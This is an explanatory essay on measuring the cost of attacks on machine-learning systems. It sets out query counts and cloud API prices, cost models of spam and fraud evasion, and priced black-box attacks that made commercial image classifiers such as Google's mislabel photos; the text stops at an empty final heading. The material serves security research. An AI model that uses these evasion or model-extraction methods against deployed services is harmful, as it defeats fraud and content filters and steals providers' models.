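# Measuring what attacks on machine-learning systems cost: queries, dollars and hardware

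## What is being counted: queries, prices, equipment and time

Machine-learning systems filter email, screen card payments, label photographs and answer questions using patterns learned from examples. Researchers who attack these systems to study their weaknesses often report the resources the attack required. Some count the inputs they sent, some give a sum in dollars, and others list the equipment they bought or the hours they worked. These figures are hard to compare, and a dollar figure can be out of date within months.

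In an evasion attack, someone prepares an input that makes a trained model give the output the attacker wants instead of the correct or intended one. A spammer who rewords an advertisement until it gets through the filter is doing this by hand. *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (He, Meng and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 245 publications, also uses the name "adversarial attack" and describes the usual method, in which the attacker changes a normal input so slightly that a person would hardly notice.

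In an extraction attack, the attacker uses a model's outputs, or physical emissions from the machine that runs it, to copy the model or to recover its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) or its training data. For example, a furniture dealer might pay an online service to label photographs of stock, keep every photograph with its label, train a private model on the collection and cancel the subscription. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that someone who has copied a spam or fraud filter can use that knowledge to evade the original, so the price of an extraction may be part of the price of an evasion.

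The furniture dealer cannot see inside the service's model. Researchers call this black-box access, which means an attacker can only send queries and read the answers. A query is one input sent to a model and the answer returned. Black-box access is usual in machine learning as a service (MLaaS), where a provider runs a model and charges for access over the internet, per call or per unit of text. When Tramèr and colleagues compared such services in 2016, Google and Amazon offered only black-box access to the models that customers trained with them, while BigML, a smaller firm, also let customers download theirs. Google and BigML let customers charge other people to query their models. Customers who did so had to keep their models secret while letting anyone who paid send queries.

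### The units of cost

An attacker with black-box access learns only from the model's answers, so queries are the natural thing to count. The number needed depends on the model and on what its interface returns. Logistic regression, a basic kind of classifier, multiplies each of *d* input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and turns the total into a confidence *p* between 0 and 1. An attacker who receives *p* can undo the last step by taking the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Each answer then gives one linear equation in *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 queries on random inputs will very probably determine all of them, which means 51 queries for a model with 50 inputs. If the service returns only a label such as "spam", each answer carries much less information, and Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries for some kinds of model.

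Query counts have the advantage of staying the same when a provider changes its prices. But they leave out work that attackers do away from the service, for instance on a surrogate, a model the attacker trains or runs locally to stand in for the target. They also leave out how many queries the provider flagged as malicious, which can lead to a closed account. And one query can be billed as several items. Microsoft's image service counts a single call that asks for tags, faces and adult content as three transactions, according to its price page, *Azure Vision in Foundry Tools*. Similarly, the image service from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, counts running several functions on one image as processing several images, according to *Amazon Rekognition pricing*.

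To turn queries into dollars, researchers usually multiply them by the provider's published list price on a stated date. The choice of price can change the result a great deal. Tramèr and colleagues trained a decision tree in their own BigML account, as a stand-in for a victim's, and copied it exactly with 4,013 queries. BigML's price for 1,000 queries started at between $0.10 and $5, depending on the subscription, so the same attack could cost about $0.40 or about $20. List prices also leave out discounts and free credit, and an attacker with stolen or resold access does not pay them.

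Two kinds of computing time are easy to confuse: time spent waiting for the attacked service to respond, and machine time that the attacker pays for, typically to train a surrogate model. Tramèr and colleagues report that copying one Amazon model took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and that the BigML tree took 2,088 seconds. Nearly all of this was waiting, since Amazon's service needed about a tenth of a second per query and BigML's about half a second. These times therefore reflect the speed of the service more than the effort of the attack. For paid machine time, elapsed time can understate the amount used. In an example on AWS's price page, AWS bills nine hours for a training job that runs for four and a half hours on two machines.

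For attacks in the physical world, such as stickers on a road sign or an antenna held near a chip, researchers tend to publish a bill of materials, a priced list of the parts they bought. The list seldom includes the oscilloscope or printer the laboratory already owned, or the prototypes that failed. It can also overstate the cost of a second attack, since most of the equipment can be reused.

Hours of human work are the hardest quantity to find and often the largest expense. Someone has to choose the attack, write the code, notice when the attack stalls and try something else. At an assumed $50 an hour, three hours of this work cost $150, which is more than the provider's entire bill in the next example.

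### The basic sum

Most dollar figures for attacks on an online service come from one short formula:

cost = fixed cost + (queries − free allowance) × price per query

The fixed cost is what the attacker pays once to prepare, for example to train a surrogate model or buy a camera. The rest is close to a marginal cost, which the attacker pays again for each additional target. An attacker who stays within the free allowance pays only the fixed cost.

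Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* lists label detection at $1.50 per 1,000 units after the first 1,000 each month, which are free. With no fixed cost, 100,000 image queries cost (100,000 − 1,000) × $0.0015 = $148.50. Google bills separately for the location of each object in the image, at $2.25 per 1,000 after another 1,000 free units, so an attacker who wants both labels and locations pays $371.25.

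The fixed cost can be above zero if the attacker trains a surrogate model. AWS charges $1 per hour to train a custom image model and says that nine out of ten such models take under 24 hours. At that rate, a surrogate would usually add less than $24 to the $148.50.

The price per query falls with volume. Google charges $1.50 per 1,000 labels up to five million a month and $1.00 per 1,000 beyond that. Ten million queries in a month therefore cost 4,999 × $1.50 plus 5,000 × $1.00, or $12,498.50, an average of about $1.25 per 1,000. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) assume that every query costs the attacker a fixed dollar amount. This is a fair simplification for an attack of a few thousand queries but not for one of tens of millions.

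Even a small free allowance can matter, because attackers can avoid paying by spreading their queries over a longer period. Microsoft's price list for China, *Azure AI Services*, includes a free tier of 5,000 image transactions a month, at no more than 20 a minute. An attacker could send 100,000 queries over 20 months without paying. AWS gives new customers up to $200 in credit, about twice what 100,000 image queries cost at its list price. A paper that prices such an attack at $99 is correct at list price, though a new customer might pay nothing.

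### Tariffs from 2016 to 2026

Google opened its image service to the public in February 2016. Ramanathan (2016), in *Google Cloud Vision API enters Beta, open to all to try!*, announced label detection for as little as $2 per 1,000 images and text recognition for $0.60. By November Google had cut its prices by about 80%, which Craft (2016), in *Google Cloud Machine Learning family grows with new API, editions and pricing*, attributed to the company's own specialised chips. AWS made a smaller cut five years later, announced in *Amazon Rekognition reduces pricing of all Image APIs by up to 38%* (2021). Oracle entered the market later and charges much less. In an example in its *AI Vision Pricing*, 100,000 images cost $25.

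The table lists these prices alongside those that researchers recorded at the time. The prediction services ran models that customers had trained, while the image services ran the provider's own models.

| Date | Service | List price per 1,000 queries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Google, predictions from customers' models | $0.50 minimum | Tramèr and colleagues |
| 2016 | BigML, predictions from customers' models | from $0.10–$5.00, by subscription | Tramèr and colleagues |
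| March 2016 | Google Cloud Vision, labels | from $2.00 | Ramanathan |
| 2019 | Amazon, online predictions | $0.10 | Chandrasekaran and colleagues |
| 2019 | Microsoft, online predictions | $0.50 | Chandrasekaran and colleagues |
| About 2020 | Google Cloud Vision, labels | $1.50 | He and colleagues |
| About 2020 | Amazon image recognition | $1.30 | He and colleagues |
| November 2021 | Amazon Rekognition, first million a month | $1.00 | AWS |
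| September 2025 | Google Cloud Vision, labels, up to 5 million a month | $1.50 | Google Cloud |
| April 2026 | Oracle Vision, image classification | $0.25 | Oracle |
| July 2026 | Amazon Rekognition, first million a month | $1.00 | AWS |
| December 2026 | Microsoft Azure Vision, image embeddings | $0.10 | Microsoft |

The price in the last row is for an image embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a picture, so it cannot be compared directly with the price of a label.

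The two best-known image services have hardly changed their prices for the volumes that most attacks need. Google's price of $1.50 is the same in 2025 as in the survey by He and colleagues. Amazon charged $1.00 per 1,000 for the first million images a month both before and after its 2021 price cut, and still does in 2026. The cut helped only large customers. AWS calculates that the monthly bill for 120 million images fell from $70,200 to $43,450, while customers with 100,000 images stayed in the first tier and saved nothing. The bill for 100,000 images has risen from $95 in 2021 to $99 now, because the free allowance has shrunk from 5,000 images a month to 1,000 for each group of functions.

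Google's 80% price cut is just as hard to apply to a particular attack. Another Google announcement describes it as a saving for large-scale deployments. An 80% cut would have lowered the $2 price for labels to $0.40, but the lowest list price for labels in 2025 was $1.00. The lowest price for text recognition was $0.60 in both February 2016 and 2025. Either the cut did not apply to these prices or Google later raised them. Updating a 2016 figure therefore requires the old and new prices for the exact feature and volume.

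Even sources from the same period disagree slightly on prices. He et al. give Amazon's price as $1,300 per million queries, but Amazon's own figure for its Virginia data centres is $1,000. They may have used the price for another region, but they do not specify one. Chandrasekaran et al. note that in 2019 Google also charged for predictions from customers' models by the hour of machine time. Under that pricing, a query count alone is not enough to calculate the dollar cost.

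Language models have a different unit again. Providers bill by the token, a word or a piece of a word, and charge separately for the text a user sends (input) and the text the model generates (output). As OpenAI explains on a help page, the bill is the sum of each kind of token multiplied by its own rate. The price per query in the basic sum becomes

input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

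and two attacks with equal query counts can differ in cost by a factor of a hundred. The next table applies recent list prices to 100,000 queries of 500 input and 200 output tokens each, or 50 million and 20 million tokens in all. The prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and from Google's price page for its Gemini models.

| Date | Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 100,000 queries |
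|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | $8.00 | $40.00 | $1,200 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | $2.00 | $10.00 | $300 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $8.00 | $40.00 | $1,200 |
| August 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | $2.00 | $12.00 | $340 |
| August 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | $0.75 | $3.75 | $112.50 |

These prices change faster than those for images, and they both rise and fall. The version before Claude Fable 5.2 cost $10 and $50, and the price drop from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra was the same, so the $1,200 would have been $1,500 one version earlier. Google's small, fast models have become more expensive. In September 2025 Google listed Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.10 and $0.40, so the same work would have cost $13. With Gemini 3.7 Flash it costs $112.50, and the price doubles to $225 on January 1, 2027. Gemini 3.7 Flash is a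 different and more capable model, so an attack that worked on the old one might need more or fewer queries.

It is easy to underestimate the token count. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and Google charges for those "thinking" tokens at the output rate. If Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 2,000 of them per answer, the $340 in the table would become $2,740 for the same questions and answers of the same length. Discounts can lower the cost. All three companies list half-price rates, which Google and Anthropic tie to batch processing, where the user submits many queries together. That suits a furniture dealer with a folder of photographs but is little use to an attacker who has to read each answer before choosing the next query. OpenAI also charges $0.40 instead of $8 per million for GPT-6.2 Astra input tokens that it has recently processed and stored, so an attack that sends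 the same long opening every time costs less than its token count suggests.

A report that an attack "cost $150" is therefore of little use a few years later unless it also gives the number of queries, the provider and feature, and the date of the prices. With those, a reader can easily recalculate the cost at other prices. For example, 100,000 images cost $148.50 at Google's 2025 prices and would cost $25 at Oracle's 2026 prices. For language models, the reader needs separate counts of input and output tokens, because output costs five or six times as much as input for every model in the table.

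### Failed attempts and the victim's loss

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Because some attempts fail, the cost per success is higher than the cost per attempt. The cost per success is total spending, including spending on failed attempts, divided by the number of successes. If every attempt costs about the same, it equals the cost per attempt divided by the success rate.

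Suppose an attacker tries to make Google's service mislabel 100 photographs and gives up on any photograph after 1,400 queries. Forty attempts succeed, after 400 queries on average, and sixty reach the limit. The successes take 16,000 queries and the failures 84,000, for a total of 100,000 queries costing $148.50. That is about $1.49 per attempt and $3.71 per success. A researcher who averaged only over the successful attempts would report 400 queries, or $0.60, which is about a sixth of the actual cost per success. A limit of 700 queries would have halved the cost of the sixty failures, but it would also have turned some of the slower successes into failures.

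Extraction has no such clear line between success and failure, because a copy can match the original more or less closely. Tramèr and colleagues measure how often the two agree, both on inputs like those in the training data and on inputs drawn uniformly from everything the model could accept. A copy may do well on one measure and badly on the other. A price for an extraction attack is incomplete without the level of agreement the attack achieved and the inputs used to measure it.

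What the attacker pays also differs from what the victim loses. Tramèr and colleagues describe a provider that recovers the expense of training a model through fees for later predictions. The business fails if a customer can train and copy a model for less than those fees. Suppose 100,000 labelled photographs are enough for the furniture dealer's copy, at $148.50 for the labels and $24 for the training, and the dealer has ten million more photographs to label. Google would charge $12,498.50 to label them in one month. Running the copy would cost $4,000 at the rate in one of AWS's examples, which assumes about 10,000 images an hour on a custom model at $4 an hour. The dealer spends $4,172.50 in all and saves $8,326. Google loses up to $12,498.50 in sales, less whatever it would have spent on serving them, but it receives the $148.50 that a researcher would report as the cost of the queries.

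In an evasion attack, the loss is not tied to the price of the queries. The loss from a fraudulent payment that gets past a filter depends on the size of the payment, so a few cents' worth of queries can precede a loss of ten dollars or ten thousand. That loss falls on a bank or a cardholder who may have no dealings with the company that runs the model.

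## Theories of attacker cost

Whether an attacker would carry out a $150 attack depends on what the attacker stands to gain and on whether a cheaper attack would achieve the same result. Computer scientists began to include both factors in formal models in the early 2000s, often using spam filters as their example.

### A game with prices

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes evasion as a game between someone who runs a classifier, such as a spam filter, and a spammer who can alter messages before sending them. Each alteration has a cost, and the spammer earns a fixed amount for each spam message that gets through.

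The filter in their game is naive Bayes, a simple method that scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the scores and flags the message if the total is above a threshold. The spammer works out how far above the threshold a message lies and looks for the cheapest set of changes that would bring it down. The spammer makes those changes only if

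*W*(*x*, *x*′) < Δ*U*

where *W* is the total price of turning message *x* into message *x*′, and Δ*U* is what the spammer gains by getting it past the filter. If even the cheapest disguise costs more than that, the spammer sends the message unaltered and the filter catches it.

The filter's operator then responds with a new filter. Because the operator knows the spammer's costs, they can work out which spam messages the spammer would have turned into any given incoming message. The new filter adds up the probabilities of those originals. A message with just enough innocent words to pass the old filter now looks suspicious, because a spammer with these costs would send exactly that.

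Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. They set the gain at 20 units and deducted 1 unit for each added word, so the spammer could add up to 20 words per message without a net loss. The table gives the results for the lowest of the three penalties they tried for blocking legitimate mail.

| What the spammer can do | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the filter that expects disguises |
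|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 of 481 | – |
| Add words, 1 unit each | 481 | 93 |
| Add words, 0.1 units per character | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words with synonyms, 1 unit each | 408 | 164 |

The recovery from 481 to 93 assumes that both players know each other's prices and gains and that the spammer also knows the filter's scores. Dalvi and colleagues concede that this is unlikely in practice, though they think each side could make a rough guess. The recovery also may not last. When they let both players keep moving, the filter's performance in the word-adding game swung between two levels and never settled. Words that looked innocent in one round became suspicious in the next, so spammers dropped them, which made them look innocent again.

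The prices are also invented. A spammer who earned 5 units per message could afford only a quarter as many words, so some of the 481 messages might not have been worth disguising.

### The cheapest change that gets through

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, drop the assumption that the attacker knows the classifier. Their attacker has black-box access and sees only whether the classifier flags an input. The attacker starts with one flagged input, one unflagged input and a cost function *a*(*x*), which gives the cost of using input *x* instead of the ideal one. For a spammer, the ideal input is the email that sells the most. The minimal adversarial cost is then

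MAC = the smallest *a*(*x*) among all inputs *x* that the classifier does not flag

Lowd and Meek call a family of classifiers "ACRE learnable" (for adversarial classifier reverse engineering) if some method always finds an unflagged input at this minimum cost with a polynomial number of queries. The number of queries may grow with, say, the square or cube of the number of features, but may not double with every feature added. It may also grow with the length of the descriptions of the classifier and the two starting inputs. If the method guarantees only a cost within *k* times the minimum, the family is "ACRE *k*-learnable".

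Lowd and Meek's main result concerns linear classifiers, which flag an input if the weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold. They assume that features can take any numerical value and that each has a fixed cost per unit of change. Under these assumptions, they prove that an attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as desired by changing only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to unit cost.

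For example, imagine an online marketplace that scores sellers for fraud as

score = 3 × (listings per hour) + 1 × (discount in percent)

and flags any score above 16. A fraudster would like to post 4 listings an hour at a 10% discount, which scores 22, so the score has to fall by 6. Each listing given up costs the fraudster $6 in income, and each percentage point of discount given up costs $1. Two fewer listings would be enough, for $12. Cutting the discount to 4% would also be enough, for $6. One fewer listing and three points less discount would cost $9. A dollar spent on the discount lowers the score by 1, while a dollar spent on listings lowers it by only 0.5, so no mixture can beat changing the discount alone.

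The fraudster does not know the weights but can find their ratio with queries. The fraudster tries different discounts, halving the range each time, and finds that the flag disappears at 4%. Adding one listing per hour brings the flag back until the discount falls to 1%, so one listing weighs as much as three points of discount. Each query halves the remaining uncertainty about a weight, so doubling the precision takes only one more query.

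Features that are either present or absent, such as words in an email, are harder. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method for it. If all changes cost the same, though, the attacker can still get within twice the minimum cost. The attacker starts from a legitimate message and moves it toward the spam message, at each step undoing one difference or replacing two differences with one, for as long as the filter lets the result through.

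Lowd and Meek tested a faster version of this method on filters trained with 500,000 Hotmail messages. Against a naive Bayes filter, an attacker with a dictionary of 23,000 words needed a median of 23 word changes and 261,000 queries. With a list of only 1,000 common words, the medians were 34 changes and 25,000 queries. More than half of the attacks came within 17% of the minimum cost, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a starting point. That happened in 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against a second type of filter.

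A polynomial number of queries can still be expensive. If a query to the filter cost as much as one of Google's image labels, 261,000 queries would cost $390 and 25,000 would cost $36. The shorter word list would save $354 but require 11 more changes to the message. Lowd and Meek's theory cannot determine which option is better for the attacker, because their cost function covers only the changes.

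*Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers* (Suya, Tian and colleagues, 2017) combines the two costs. Its attacker can change an input only up to a fixed limit and tries to use as few queries as possible, since each one may cost money or expose the attacker. The attack uses the answers so far to estimate which input is most likely to succeed next. Against a neural network that filtered spam, with a change limit of 10, it needed 16 queries, compared with more than 400 for random guessing. The gap between 16 and Lowd and Meek's 261,000 is little evidence of which method is better, because Suya and colleagues used only 55 features and a filter that also returned its confidence.

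### Prices in place of distances

Suya and colleagues measure the cost of changes as a distance, adding up how much each feature changes. Research on images similarly tends to limit how far an altered image may be from the original. But distance can be a poor guide to cost. In the marketplace example, giving up two listings is the smallest change, yet it costs twice as much as giving up six points of discount.

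A small change to an image's pixels is not necessarily cheap. An attacker who uploads a file can edit every pixel for free, but has to pay for the queries or computing time needed to find an edit that works. A tighter limit on the edit usually makes this search longer, because fewer of the permitted images fool the model. An attacker who can only change the scene in front of a camera may find a faint, precise pattern harder to produce than a large sticker.

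For data in tables, such as payment records, distance can be meaningless. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, ask whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is a small change. They replace distance with the total price of changing the features. Raising a value can have a different price from lowering it, and the price need not be proportional to the size of the change. In one of their examples, a loan applicant improves a credit score by paying someone with a perfect score to share credit. They assume that each deal costs $10,000 and closes half the remaining gap to the maximum score of 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 then costs the same as going from 0.9 to 0.95, although the first increase is five times as large.

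Kireev and colleagues consider two kinds of attacker. One has a fixed budget and will make any change within it:

*c*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *ε*

The other wants a profit of at least *τ* from each attack, and so spends more on valuable targets:

*g*(*x*) − *c*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *τ*

Here *c* is the cost of the changes and *g* is the gain if the attack succeeds. If *τ* is $10, this attacker would spend up to $10 to get a $20 payment through and up to $1,990 on a $2,000 payment.

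They tested both on about 600,000 card transactions. They priced a change of device type at $0.10, a new email domain at $0.20 and a different type of payment card at $20, roughly what a card cost on darknet markets at the time. Averaged over three models, the attack succeeded on 45% of transactions with a budget of $10 and on 57% with $30. Attackers with $10 could not afford a different card, so they could change only the device type and email domain, for at most $0.30. About four fifths of the successes possible with a $30 budget therefore required no more than $0.30.

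Apart from the card, these prices are mostly guesses. Kireev and colleagues argue that defenders need only a lower bound on prices, since a model that withstands attackers who can change a device for $0.10 also withstands attackers for whom the same change costs more. Guessing the attacker's budget too low is more dangerous. Attackers with $1,000 made large profits against models trained to resist a $10 budget. On home-loan applications, training against a fixed budget sometimes increased the profits of attackers who spent more on larger loans.

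Another defence is to ignore every feature that an attacker could change. For a model that detects automated Twitter accounts, this lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%. For card fraud, it lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5%, so the added safety would come with more mistakes on ordinary transactions.

### When an attack pays

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposes measuring the security of any computer system by its cost to break. This is the least that anyone could expect to spend on finding and exploiting a weakness, and a company can estimate it by offering rewards for weaknesses. Schechter suggests that a system that costs $1,000 to break might be strong enough to protect $100 from a thief, but adds in a footnote that this fails if the thief can spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

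Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, work out what happens when the thief can do so. Many organisations install the same software, so a thief who finds one weakness can rob them one after another until somebody discovers the method and the maker repairs the software. If all the targets are alike, the weakness is worth

*E* = (*p* × *L* − *q* × *F*) / *d*

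where *p* is the chance that a theft succeeds, *L* is the value of the loot, *q* is the chance of being convicted, *F* is the cost of the punishment in dollars, and *d* is the chance that a theft exposes the weakness and leads to a repair. Suppose the loot is $100, half of all thefts succeed, and each carries a 1% chance of a $1,000 fine. Each theft then brings in $40 on average. If 5% of thefts lead to a repair, the thief can expect 20 thefts and $800, which is too little to justify spending $1,000 on finding the weakness. If only 2.5% do, the expected total is $1,600 and the attack pays.

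A thief who automates an attack can rob many targets before anyone fixes the flaw, but each target raises the risk of losing everything. If all targets hold equal loot and each adds one percentage point to that risk, expected profit peaks at about 50 targets, when the thief has an even chance of ending up with nothing.

Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, states a general condition for attackers who want money. The average gain per attack must exceed the average cost:

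E[*G*] − *C* > 0

The average has to include failed attacks, and the cost has to include finding suitable victims and turning access into money, which Herley considers much harder than it looks. For example, banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a stolen password is often worth little.

Even a $5 attack may not be worth making if it brings in less than $5 on average. Suppose a thief spends $5 on each attempt to make a fraudulent payment of $200. One attempt in ten gets past the fraud filter, and the bank reverses four out of five of those payments before the thief can withdraw the money. A thousand attempts cost $5,000. A hundred get past the filter, 20 pay out, and the thief receives $4,000, for an average loss of $1 per attempt. A researcher who counted every evasion as a success would report a cost per success of $50, well below the $200 payment, but the cost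 per payment that the thief keeps is $250.

The result changes if part of the $5,000 is a fixed cost. Suppose $3,000 was spent learning how the filter works. The marginal cost is then $2 per attempt, while the average gain is still $4. The thief breaks even after 1,500 attempts and profits after that, unless the filter changes first.

The thief could also make the attack profitable by choosing better targets, but Herley shows how hard this is when good targets are rare. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, he has to find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among the good targets as among everyone else. Spam and other attacks that reach everyone at almost no extra cost avoid this problem, but Herley notes that they are a minority of attack types and easy for defenders to notice.

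None of this applies to attackers who do not need a profit, such as someone who wants to embarrass a company.

### The worst case and the likely case

Researchers disagree about whether cost should count in judging a defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue that a defence deserves no credit for assuming a weak attacker, such as one with artificially limited computing power. If two defences are equally robust except that an attack takes one second against the first and ten seconds against the second, they do not consider the second more secure.

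Athalye and colleagues base this on a study of nine defences for image classifiers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven hid or scrambled the gradient, the information that tells an attacker which way to adjust each pixel. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, while keeping to the defenders' limits on image changes. One defence resized and padded each image at random, and its designers had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. The researchers carried out such an attack and reduced the model's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

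Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that threat models, the descriptions of the attacker that a defence is meant to stop, must include costs for both the attacker and the defender. They recommend that the defender first compare the attacker's likely gain with the cost of the attack to judge how likely it is, then estimate the damage, and pay for a countermeasure only if the risk justifies it. They want the attacker's costs to include human work, which researchers often leave out. They quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that building a tool that produces many different attacks without obvious common traces costs criminals more than computing the altered input.

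The two groups mostly ask different questions. Athalye and colleagues ask whether a defence works as its designers claim, and one successful attack is enough to show that it does not, whatever the attack cost. Apruzzese and colleagues ask which attacks a company should pay to stop. They accept that researchers may study attackers with perfect knowledge who can break any system, but they think a company with a limited budget should deal with common attacks first.

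The groups do conflict over a defence that only makes attacks more expensive. At $4 an hour for a machine, lengthening an attack from one second to ten adds about one cent to its price, which would not stop anyone trying to steal $200. An increase from $10 to $100 might stop many thieves, though the defence would be no better at resisting a determined attacker.

How long such an increase lasts depends on where the cost comes from. A better algorithm can sharply reduce the number of queries or the computing time, as the attack on the random-resizing defence showed. It does not lower the price of a stolen payment card, although it may remove the need for one. For query and computing costs, the worst-case view is safer, because today's cost may reflect only the best attack found so far. Schechter's definition has the same implication, since the cost to break is the lowest cost for anyone. If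 researchers count everything they spent on a successful attack, including labour, the total is an upper bound on the cost to break, because somebody else may still find a cheaper way.

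## Experiments that price evasion by the query

In papers on image classifiers published since 2018, the implied cost of one successful adversarial image ranges from about $4,000 to less than a cent. Attack methods improved a great deal in that time, but the cost also depends on what the service returns, which errors count as a success, and how much of the work runs on the attacker's own computers.

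### Why the search takes so many queries

An attacker with black-box access cannot calculate the gradient, so they have to find out by trial which changes to an image help. The simplest method is to raise and lower each colour value in turn. A picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 such values, so one full round takes 536,406 queries, as Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) note in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. At Google's price of $1.50 per 1,000 labels, that round would cost $805, and an attack needs many rounds. Ilyas and colleagues instead add random noise to the whole image, record how the model's output changes, and combine 50 such trials into a rough estimate of the gradient, so each step takes 50 queries.

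The attack works best if the service returns scores. When the confidence in "skiing" drops from 91% to 90%, the attacker knows that the last change helped. If the service returns only the word "skiing", the attacker sees the same answer before and after the change. Ilyas and colleagues therefore make 50 noisy copies of each trial image and use the number of times the label they want comes up as a substitute score. This raises the number of queries per step from 50 to 2,500.

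The researchers tested three levels of access to a classifier that they ran themselves. It had been trained on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. The attack could change each colour value by at most 5% of its range and had to produce a particular wrong label, picked at random.

- With scores for every label, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images and took a median of 11,550 queries, which would cost $17 at Google's price.
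- With only the top label and its score, it succeeded on 93.6% and took 49,624 queries, or $74.
- With only the top label, it succeeded on 90% and took 2.7 million queries, or $4,050.

Removing the last score multiplied the queries by 54, close to the factor of 50 that the noisy copies add to each step.

An attack is cheaper when any wrong label will do than when the attacker needs a specific one. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) measured both cases in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. Their method picks a random direction, adds a small amount of it to the image and keeps the change if the confidence in the correct label falls. If not, it tries subtracting the same amount. With all scores available, the attack averaged 1,665 queries ($2.50) for any wrong label and 7,899 ($11.85) for a specific one.

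### Bills for commercial services

Ilyas and colleagues estimated the cost of a hypothetical attack on Clarifai's detector for explicit images. Clarifai charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, so a million queries would cost about $2,400. Their one actual attack on a commercial service made Google's service label a photograph of skiers as a dog. They don't report how many queries it took, so its cost is unknown.

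Guo and colleagues priced an attack on Google's image-labeling service. They estimated that rival methods could cost up to $150 per image, for 100,000 queries, so they compared their own method with only one other. On 50 photographs, they tried to remove all three of Google's top labels within 5,000 queries, or $7.50 per image. Their method succeeded on about 70% of the photographs and the rival on 25%. Their 15 failures would have cost $112.50, so the cost per success was at least $3.20, and at most $10.70 if every attempt used all 5,000 queries. The rival's cost per success was between $22.50 and $30.

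Later attacks on Google needed far fewer queries. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports a 91% success rate with an average of 2.9 queries per image. The attackers did most of the work on 20 surrogate models, which they used to prepare each image before sending it. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that used only the top label and no surrogate during the search. It starts from a pattern based on the kinds of image detail classifiers are most sensitive to, then adjusts whole patches of the pattern at a time. The attack fooled Google on every test image with an average of 19 queries. It averaged 20 queries on the services of Imagga, Tencent and Baidu, and succeeded on 100%, 75% and 90% of images respectively.

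The table applies the same price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries to all these results and ignores free allowances.

| Source | Target | What the attacker sees | Goal | Success | Queries per image | Bill per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | Local classifier | All scores | Chosen label | 99.2% | 11,550 (median) | $17.33 |
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | Local classifier | Top label only | Chosen label | 90% | 2.7 million (median) | $4,050 |
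| Guo and colleagues, 2019 | Local classifier | All scores | Chosen label | 100% | 7,899 (mean) | $11.85 |
| Guo and colleagues, 2019 | Local classifier | All scores | Any error | 98.6% | 1,665 (mean) | $2.50 |
| Guo and colleagues, 2019 | Google | Top labels and scores | Remove top three labels | 70% | up to 5,000 | up to $7.50 |
| *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, 2022 | Google | Top labels | Change top label | 91% | 2.9 (mean) | $0.004 |
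| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Google | Top label only | Any error | 100% | 19 (mean) | $0.03 |

The $4,050 attack had to produce a chosen label and the three-cent attack did not, so their prices are not evidence that label-only attacks became 100,000 times cheaper between 2018 and 2026. The attacks on Google also had different goals. Changing only the top label is easier than removing the top three, because Google may label the same picture both "skiing" and "ski", and an attack can succeed by swapping one for the other.

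A fairer comparison uses label-only attacks that try to cause any error on the same type of network. Guo and colleagues list three such methods from 2017 and 2018, which averaged between 30,000 and 123,407 queries, or $45 to $185. Liu and colleagues' method averaged 180 queries, or $0.27. The two papers measure the size of the image change differently, but that is unlikely to explain most of the more than hundredfold gap.

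*SoK*, a review of 164 black-box attacks by Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), found that with a limit of 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks with full scores almost always succeeded. Commercial services often return scores for only the top few labels, and the reviewers found only one earlier attack designed for that case. They built a better one, but an attack that ignored the scores still beat it over most of the range. Query counts for such services may therefore be high partly because few researchers have tried to lower them.

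Time can be a tighter limit than money. Microsoft's paid face-recognition service allows ten queries a second by default, according to *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025). At that rate, 2.7 million queries would take just over three days, and 19 would take about two seconds. Both times assume the provider does not block the account.

### Averages, caps and medians

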